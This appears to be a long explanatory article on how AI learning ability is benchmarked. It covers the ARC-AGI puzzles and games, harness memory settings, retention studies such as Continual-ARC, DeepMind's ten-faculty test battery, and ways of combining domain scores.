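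| | Position of the grey cell in the top, middle and bottom rows | Colour of those rows in the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration A** | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
| **Demonstration B** | right, right, left | green, green, red |
| **Test** | left, middle, middle | ? |

Demonstration A fits both the correct rule and a rule that always colours the rows green, yellow and red from top to bottom. Demonstration B excludes the second rule because its middle row is green. The answer is therefore red, yellow, yellow.

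ARC tries to hold priors and experience roughly constant and then counts correct answers, rather than calculating Chollet's formula. Every solver sees the same few demonstrations, and each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising one answer does not help with the next. The puzzles rely only on a sense of objects, goal-directed action, small numbers and basic geometry, which developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge and think people are born with. They contain no words or cultural symbols. Chollet adds that nobody should use such a test on an AI system with more built-in knowledge than Core Knowledge.

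For years, specialised programs did better than language models on the puzzles. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the language model GPT-3 scored 0 per cent that year, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, then scored 75.7 per cent within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

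ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the first version's format but required more reasoning steps. People needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, up from 30. ARC Prize reported a best competition score of 24 per cent that year, at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in December 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent.

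These percentages don't show how much computation each system used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet's formula leaves out computation, so a system that uses a lot of it could still be an efficient learner in his sense. But with enough computation, a system can also try a huge number of possible rules until one fits, and its accuracy score would be the same as if it had found the rule quickly.

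### ARC-AGI-3

The first two versions give the solver all its evidence at the start, but ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, requires the solver to find it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test, describes a collection of small games designed by an in-house studio. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, a move can be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win. AI models learn from the prompt only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to send their moves.

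The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first introduces the basic idea and is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers ran up to a million random moves to check that these later levels could not be won by accident.

They also tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. As a practical check, they asked whether a single program could solve two of their games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is based on the same idea as the formal definitions, that two things are alike if a short program can describe both, but it doesn't require finding the shortest program.

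There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly work differently. The foundation uses half of the private games to test companies' models and keeps the other half for its competition.

To compare systems with people, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of its ten players completed every level on their first attempt. It bases its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games on this rule, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

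The scoring compares how many moves people and systems need. Suppose ten people try a level and seven finish it, in 12, 15, 18, 20, 26, 31 and 50 moves. The human baseline h is the middle result, 20. The three people who failed do not count, so the baseline describes a typical successful player, who may be better than a typical player. If an AI system finishes in a moves, its score for the level is:

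S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A system that takes 20 moves scores 100 per cent. With 25 moves it scores (20/25)², or 64 per cent, and with 40 moves it scores 25 per cent. The 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from outweighing everything else. Only moves in the game count, so the system can take any amount of time between them. To save money, the foundation stops a system after five times the human baseline, which would be 100 moves here. A system that finished on the last permitted move would score 4 per cent.

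Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20 per cent. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people scores 25 per cent. The scores are close, but only the second system has shown that it can work out the whole game. A tester who wants to avoid missing a capable learner should therefore also look at how many levels the system completed.

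### The scores, and why memory settings matter so much

At launch, the four leading models that the foundation listed scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 per cent when the foundation analysed 160 of their games.

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its recent moves and brief notes, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material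 instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while producing a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

The same model scored 7.8 per cent on the foundation's leaderboard. By then it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. The score was a badly misleading measure of its ability to learn. A harness that discards a player's reasoning also discards much of what the player has learned about the game.

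Chollet accepted the correction. As The Decoder reported, he considers settings fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and testers report both the settings and the cost. The foundation now tests some models with both a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the adapter. The adapter run cost less because the model could reuse earlier work. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal reports the December results.

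| Model and date of report | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Much smaller systems also do well. In the foundation's competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent on the private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard with an openly available model. The entry tested guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves, then recorded in files which guesses it had confirmed or ruled out. Its parameters did not change in response to the test games,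 so everything it learned about a game was in its current input or its files.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore went from too hard to nearly too easy in about six months, at least for models that keep their reasoning. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Can a model reuse a rule it has inferred?

A correct output grid shows that a model got one answer right. Somebody who understands the grey-cell rule could also explain it, spot a grid that breaks it, or invent another example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether language models can do such things. For each of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, they gave the model the usual demonstrations and asked it to do five things besides the standard task:

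- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that does
- repair a pair that contains an error
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

In the grey-cell puzzle, working backwards from red, yellow, yellow gives left, middle, middle. Other programs checked all the answers automatically.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary output grids right, while MiniMax M2.5 got 72.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 got 63.4 per cent. The models passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles, 25 to 52 points below their ordinary scores. The ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five tasks on 38.6 per cent of puzzles, about the same as Claude and nearly twice as many as MiniMax. No model scored above 8 per cent on a set of 50 new handmade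 puzzles.

Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. The models did better than they would have if their results were independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others. Many failures also occur because models are inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

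To separate the effect of varying the task from the effect of repeated testing, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when it tried each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 per cent when it tried a single task five times. Asking for different uses of a rule does find extra failures, but repeating one kind of question would have found most of the failures.

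They also found that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1 per cent of the time. A correct program and a wrong answer will usually disagree, so this is less surprising than it sounds, but it does show that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently applying a misunderstood rule.

Each task ran in a new conversation, so the model had no access to the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. PotARCin therefore measures how dependable those inferences are across different uses, but cannot show whether a model retains a rule. Most models ran at low reasoning effort, and newer models have since overtaken all five models tested. The team did not measure how often people pass all five tasks, so it is unclear how far below human performance 8 per cent is.

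### Does a learned skill persist and transfer?

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) tested retention directly in *Continual-ARC*. They gave each system a stream of 200 problems based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules. Each problem had a label identifying its rule. Each rule came up eight times, often after long gaps and always with a new grid, so storing only the old answers would not help.

The system could pay one unit for a demonstration or submit an answer, and a wrong answer also cost one unit. It could buy up to eight demonstrations and make up to eight wrong attempts per problem, and failing to solve the problem cost the full 16 units. After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze the system and gave it 100 new problems based on the same 25 rules, to measure retention, and 100 based on rules it had never seen, to measure transfer. They compared its spending with that of a copy whose memory they wiped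 before every problem:

share saved = (spending with memory wiped − spending with memory) / spending with memory wiped

If the wiped copy spends four units on average and the learner spends one, the learner has saved 75 per cent.

Most of the tests used two language models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. In some runs, the model worked inside an agent harness called prime-agent, which gave it coding tools and a place to store notes between conversations. A much simpler program saved every demonstration the model bought and showed it again for free whenever the same rule returned. Another system, the program library, also had the model write a program for each rule, stored the program if it reproduced the demonstrations, and ran it when the rule returned.

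| What the system kept | Qwen: familiar rules | Qwen: new rules | GLM: familiar rules | GLM: new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved demonstrations only | 37% | none | 44% | none |
| Its own notes in the harness | none | none | 25% | none |
| Notes, with expert instructions | none | none | 74% | none |
| Program library | 65% | none | 81% | none |
| Changes to its parameters | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

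"None" means no saving that Lenton and colleagues could distinguish from chance.

Replaying old demonstrations beat an agent that could write itself notes, perhaps because a system that replays demonstrations does not need to remember the rule or decide that it is worth remembering. Suppose a rule takes three demonstrations to work out, at one unit each. A system with no memory requests them on all eight visits and uses 24 units. A system that saves them uses three units on the first visit, then works out the rule again from the same examples without using more.

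The harnesses failed to bring back useful information. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but prime-agent showed it only six stored entries per problem, which it chose before the task was known, so GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns. Lenton and colleagues also tried three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and none of the three kept the demonstrations it had bought. In prime-agent, the model never marked its entries for use in later sessions. The notes in hermes-agent contained general advice that did not reduce spending, and openclaw never moved anything into long-term memory.

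When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each rule, check it, store it and reuse it, the three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna saved 62 to 72 per cent on familiar rules. These agents could do the work once they were told what to store. Their low scores without instructions accurately describe the products as sold, but would be poor estimates of what the models can learn. The instructions did not help Qwen on its own, which suggests that its difficulty went beyond choosing what to store.

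Only training that changed the parameters helped with new rules. After each round, Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had met. In the harness, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 problems with new rules before training and 47 to 52 afterwards. Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen had solved 31 without it. Expert instructions raised its score in the harness only to between 22 and 33, so the training probably also taught it something about solving ARC puzzles. Training on two users' problems, which covered 50 rules in total, raised the saving on new rules from 29 to 40 per cent, but training on four users' problems brought no further gain.

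However, Qwen had a stronger teacher, which read expert instructions that Qwen never saw. Attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed. The result shows that parameter changes can carry a skill over to new puzzles, but the system did not learn that skill efficiently from its own experience. Most runs used fairly small models on the easiest version of ARC, so stronger models may do better at deciding what to store.

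### Is this general learning or a knack for puzzles?

All of these tests use coloured grids, and some very narrow systems do well on them. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch on only the puzzles, for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics processor. Its training data contained no English, yet it scored far above GPT-4o's 5 per cent. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Neither result suggests that the system could learn an unrelated task such as bookkeeping.

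Vakde points out that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, and a library of 160 basic operations is enough to build all 400 training rules of ARC-AGI-1. A solver with the right operations built in has a large advantage. ARC also leaves out much of what people mean by learning, such as reading a textbook or improving at a job over several months. In broader batteries of cognitive tests, learning is only one of ten faculties.

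A method that solves grid puzzles may still be useful elsewhere. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that looks for short programs to explain the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. They used a version of the approach to rediscover equations in physics and the life sciences from noisy measurements. But someone had to adapt it to the new problem, and a general learner should be able to do that kind of work itself.

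The ARC Prize Foundation replies that a score depends on what kind of system takes the test. Its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard is for general-purpose models that play, without special preparation, private games unlike the public ones. The foundation compares this to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time. It excludes harnesses designed for ARC because they can contain their designers' understanding of the games. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one public game without such a harness and 97.1 per cent with one. On another game, it scored 0 per cent both with and without the harness.

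The foundation also points to the history of ARC-AGI-1. Scores stayed low for years while larger language models improved on other benchmarks, then rose sharply when models began to reason before answering. Those reasoning models went on to become useful coding agents, so the foundation credits the puzzles with identifying an important change early. This is good evidence for the test, but it is a single case. In 2020, a search program built for grid puzzles scored higher on the same test than GPT-3, which could attempt a far wider range of tasks.

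The reply works well for high scores by unprepared, general-purpose models. When GPT-6 Astra masters dozens of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, it is learning something new each time, and a system that also writes software and proves theorems can do more than solve puzzles. The reply works less well for low scores, as the episode with OpenAI's memory settings showed, and it does not apply to systems designed for the competition.

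### Training on similar tasks

The foundation describes a simple way to prepare a model for the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Developers have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. They repeat this until the model has practised on millions of puzzles. A new private puzzle will then resemble one the model has already solved, so the model needs to learn little or nothing during the test.

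The foundation thinks this has happened with leading models, deliberately or by accident. In one of the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC files use those numbers for the colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is strong evidence that Gemini's training contained a lot of ARC material, though it does not show how much of Gemini's score came from that material.

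Continual-ARC provides a more controlled example. Training on problems from only 25 rules more than doubled the number of problems with new rules that Qwen solved in the harness. Nobody tested whether Qwen had also become better at learning a card game or an unfamiliar programming language, so the training may have improved its general ability to learn or only its ability to solve ARC puzzles.

In Chollet's terms, practice on similar puzzles moves part of the solution into the system's starting state. This raises the system's priors (P) and lowers the generalization difficulty (GD), so the same percentage of correct answers should earn less credit. ARC reports the uncorrected percentage because nobody can calculate the correction. Chollet's original condition, that systems with more than Core Knowledge should not take the test, would exclude every modern language model.

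*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its competition, concludes that the performance of leading reasoning models is still limited by what their training covered. AI solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, but training covers mathematics about as well as any subject, so these results show how much a model can do in well-covered areas. ARC-AGI-3 has private games that differ from its public ones, which is meant to reduce the effect of practice. The best check would be to test a model on both ARC and an unrelated family of unfamiliar tasks, before and after ARC-style training. If only its ARC score rose, the training would have taught it the puzzles rather than a general ability to learn.

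## Test batteries that track cognitive functions

The ARC puzzles and games cover a few ways of learning, always with coloured grids. Psychologists who want a fuller picture of a person use a battery, a set of tests that each target a different mental function. They look at the separate results as well as the total, partly because a person can lose one function and keep the others. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts or events and needed care for the rest of his life, yet he later scored above average on an intelligence test.

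An AI system's average score can hide a missing function in the same way. Suppose a system scores 60 per cent on nine functions and 0 on the tenth, memory for new information. Its average is 54 per cent, the same as that of a system that scores 54 on all ten. Raising one of the nine from 60 to 70 would add one point to the average, and so would raising memory from 0 to 10. But the gain in memory could matter much more, because a system that retains a little of what it learns can begin to build on it.

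### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a plan for a test battery that would cover the whole range of human thinking. It lists ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues consider important for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will be unable to do some things most people can do, but they say researchers still need to show how each faculty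 relates to performance on real tasks.

Under learning they list six abilities. The tests in the last column are invented examples.

| Kind of learning | What the system has to do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept formation** | Work out what the members of a category have in common | Sort pictures of imaginary animals after seeing a few labelled ones |
| **Associative learning** | Learn which things occur together | Learn which of several symbols comes before an alarm |
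| **Reinforcement learning** | Learn from rewards and penalties | Find out by trial which of four buttons pays best |
| **Observational learning** | Learn by watching somebody else | Play an unfamiliar card game after watching three rounds |
| **Procedural learning** | Improve a skill through practice | Type faster on a rearranged keyboard |
| **Language learning** | Pick up new words and grammar | Translate from a made-up language after studying a short guide |

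One of these abilities can work while another is impaired. Molaison could not learn new facts, but his procedural learning still worked. He got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he never remembered having done it before. A good score on one row of the table is therefore weak evidence about the others. This limits what can be inferred from ARC scores, because ARC mostly tests concept formation and, in the games, learning from consequences.

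This scheme places retention under memory, so a system that takes in new information and later loses it has failed to remember, not failed to learn. Burnell and colleagues admit that the two failures are hard to tell apart in practice. A tester could try to separate them by giving the same test right after the lesson and again a week later. The delay matters because many current systems learn only during training or from the current input, and Burnell and colleagues think a truly adaptable system should also keep what it learns while in use. The scheme places some skills that help a learner under metacognition, such as judging how well one knows something and deciding what to study next.

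### How the DeepMind protocol would work

The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, stay private so that nobody can train on them, and vary in difficulty and format. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Varying the format helps prevent a system from scoring well just because it is good at, say, multiple-choice questions.

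Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, roughly a US high-school education. They chose this group because many real tasks require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through education.

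Finally, testers calculate the share of people the system outperformed on each faculty. If 2,000 people take the learning tasks and the system does better than 1,300 of them, it is at the 65th percentile for learning. The ten percentiles form its cognitive profile. A percentile can differ a lot from the percentage of correct answers. For example, a system that gets 90 per cent right is near the bottom if nearly everybody gets 98 per cent.

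Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. They say a system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in it. They would want further checks before drawing conclusions even from the third profile, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

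Reaching the median on all ten faculties is a strict standard. At least half the sample must fall below the median on at least one faculty, and probably most people do, because few are good at everything. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the true share is higher, but a system at the 51st percentile on every faculty would still be a better all-rounder than most of the sample. An excellent learner could also fail this standard, for example because it handled social situations badly.

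Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems above the top of the human range. Two systems that outperform everybody get the same profile, even if one learns ten times as fast as the other. For such systems, testers would need to report raw measures too, such as the number of examples each system required.

The profile is also uncertain because prompts may be poor, a task may measure something other than its intended faculty, and a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. A gap of a few percentile points between two systems may therefore not reflect a real difference in ability.

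### The missing tests and the competition to fill them

Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three hypothetical systems, because many of the tests needed to profile real ones did not exist. They consider problem solving, perception and world knowledge relatively well covered, but name large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so models may have trained on them. The gap in learning is a problem for detecting general learners, because a profile could be accurate on the other nine faculties and still omit the most relevant one.

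To get more tests built, DeepMind ran a competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced $200,000 in prizes for benchmarks in the four gap areas and executive functions. Entrants had one month, from 17 March to 16 April.

Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, describes the farm games, in which the player gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new plan. Claude Haiku spent five in-game days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that committing to the farm had been a mistake, then added "I must finish what I started"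 and kept building.

The battle games give each side three creatures with hidden strengths and weaknesses against one another, and in some versions these reverse midway. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking inferior ones. By the time it committed to a choice, the strengths had reversed, and it did not explore again. Five people who tried the battle games found them trivial. That sample is far smaller than the large, representative one in DeepMind's protocol, but the result suggests that the game's difficulty did not cause the models' trouble.

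Another entry used the scheduling of staff shifts. A conventional program can calculate the best possible schedule, so the tester can score a model's attempt from 0 to 100 against it. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports average scores of 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which have up to 3,360 slots to fill. The top four models, all since superseded, did as follows:

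| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Claude came last of the four models on small and medium problems and second on large ones, so a tester who used only one size of problem could have reached the wrong conclusion about which model plans better. It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to planning. A schedule with thousands of slots requires the model to track many details and write a very long answer, and failing at either would lower the score just as poor planning would. The protocol requires tests to isolate one faculty, which is hard even with an exact scoring rule.

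nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article is mostly about another prizewinner, which readers of the forum Hacker News accused of being AI-generated. That accusation does not settle whether the entry's test works.

Asking a model how sure it is may reveal little, because it may have learned to write confident or modest phrases without using them in its decisions. Turn Bench's designer suggests making the model bet. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining to answer earns nothing. To maximise its expected points, the model should answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies p > 4(1 − p), or p > 80 per cent. The tester can then compare the questions the model chose to answer with the ones it got right. The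 method assumes that the model is trying to maximise its points, so a model that ignored the stakes would appear to misjudge its chances of being right.

### Scores based on a theory of human abilities

An earlier battery, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), did produce scores for real models. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores.

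The theory was developed by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, but are no faster than others at comparing shapes, the two memory tests probably depend on an ability that the shapes test does not. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them, and a single general factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, at least implicitly.

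Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each, so that a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
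| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points while storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Storage means taking in new information and keeping it. In the sample questions, a system must recall an address someone mentioned earlier that day, summarise the end of a novel draft it read yesterday, or format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed that week. Retrieval means accessing knowledge the system already has, and both models lost points there for making things up.

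The items most closely related to learning are worth only 15 of the battery's 100 points: 10 for storage, 4 for induction and 1 for adaptation. Induction is finding the rule behind a set of examples, as in ARC. The adaptation item uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by an unstated rule and hears only "right" or "wrong" after each one. GPT-5 scored 2 on induction and 0 on both storage and adaptation, so it got 2 of these 15 points and 55 of the other 85. Its total of 57 makes it look much better at learning than these results suggest, and a future model could gain 13 points on these items alone.

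These scores describe products from 2023 and 2025. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues listed no newer models on the project's website. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, but its successors would probably score higher, since GPT-6 Astra has worked out the unstated rules of dozens of unfamiliar games. GPT-5 also scored zero for storage, and it is harder to guess whether its successors would improve on that, because the score depends on what kinds of stored notes a tester accepts.

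*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks and gives examples, but has no fixed set of questions or automatic marking scheme. People test the system by hand, using the best material available, and decide whether it can do each task. This makes the battery harder to train for and lets it improve over time, but two graders could give the same model different totals. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts of this kind lack a robust comparison with people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100 per cent as mastery of everything tested, including calculus, so an ordinary adult could well score less.

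### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is the same as taking an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. They warn that a system with 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

A weakness lowers a geometric mean more than an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product. For the system with nine scores of 60 per cent and one of 0, the arithmetic mean is 54 per cent and the geometric mean is 0. Raising one of the nine to 70 leaves the geometric mean at 0, while raising the missing function to 10 brings it to about 50 per cent. The geometric mean reflects the importance of a missing function, but it also gives a system with nine perfect scores and one zero the same score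 as a system that can do nothing.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two. The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, which depends on a number p:

AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. For very large negative values of p, only the lowest score counts. Fourati averages the result over every p from −1 to 1:

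AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ AGI_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Fourati's calculation starts from a total score of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one percentage point above the figure in the latest version of *A Definition of AGI*. The score falls to 50 per cent at p = 0.5, 16 per cent at p = 0, and nearly zero at p = −0.5 and below. Averaged over the whole range of p, it is 24 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4.

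GPT-5 scored zero for storage, and any product that includes a zero is zero, so the 16 per cent needs explaining. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that one zero doesn't reduce the whole result to zero. The published figures are consistent with a replacement value of one millionth of full marks. In the example with nine scores of 60 per cent, replacing the zero with a millionth raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 16 per cent, while replacing it with 1 per cent raises it to about 40 per cent.

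No test of ordinary length can distinguish an ability of a millionth from one of 1 per cent, but using 1 per cent instead of a millionth would raise GPT-5's combined score from 24 to about 36. A model that remembered one address in a hundred would get the same increase, though nobody would notice the difference in use. GPT-5 remains well ahead of GPT-4 under such changes, but its score of 24 per cent should not be read as a measure of how far it is from human ability.

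Fourati compares the lower scores with results on other benchmarks, which offer some support. GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 per cent to the scores of its versions on ARC-AGI-2 (about 10 and 18 per cent), and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. But benchmark scores depend on how hard the designers made the questions, so the arithmetic mean might have been the better match if the puzzles had been easier.

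The case for penalising weaknesses assumes that a system can do no better than its worst part allows. This is true of only some tasks. A system without lasting memory can't get better at a job from month to month, but it may do very well on a problem that fits into one session. A combined score would need different weights for each of these uses. The separate scores are more useful for detecting a general learner, particularly any that have recently risen above zero.

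### Performing a function and having a mechanism for it

A memory score of zero can mean that a system does not remember or that it does not remember the way people do. A distinction that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in his 1982 book *Vision* helps separate these two cases. He argued that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the information and which steps it follows, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

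For example, a shop's cash register adds prices at the computational level. At the algorithmic level, it might work through decimal digits from right to left and carry the ones, or it might use binary numbers. At the implementation level, it might use gears or transistors. A customer who checks the receipt learns whether the register adds correctly, but not whether it uses gears or transistors.

Both batteries test what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Burnell and colleagues cite Marr when they explain this about their categories. They don't use psychologists' division of memory into short-term and long-term, because those mechanisms belong to the human brain and AI systems may have nothing similar. A system that remembered an address until the next day would pass, whether it had changed its parameters or saved a text file.

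Hendrycks and colleagues also define their tests by tasks, but they are less neutral about how a system does them. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength compensates for a weakness. For example, developers put an entire software project into a model's input because the model can't retain what it read yesterday, and they attach a search engine because the model's recall is unreliable. They think these workarounds create a brittle illusion of generality, and suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

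If two systems behave identically in every situation, there is no reason to credit only one with memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that very long inputs require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and become unworkable when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated information. If they are right, a long enough test will show a difference in behaviour between systems that rely on such inputs and systems that don't, and nobody has to decide in advance which mechanisms count as memory.

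Mechanisms matter for predicting performance outside the test. A child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 and one who knows how to multiply get the same score until a question goes beyond the tables, such as 13 × 17. In the Continual-ARC experiments, stored programs worked better than parameter changes on familiar rules but did not help with new ones. A battery that tested only retention would have ranked stored programs higher, which is the wrong order for anyone interested in transfer. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the tasks widely, and studying the mechanisms inside a network can sometimes show where a method will fail before a test does.

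### Do human categories fit machines?

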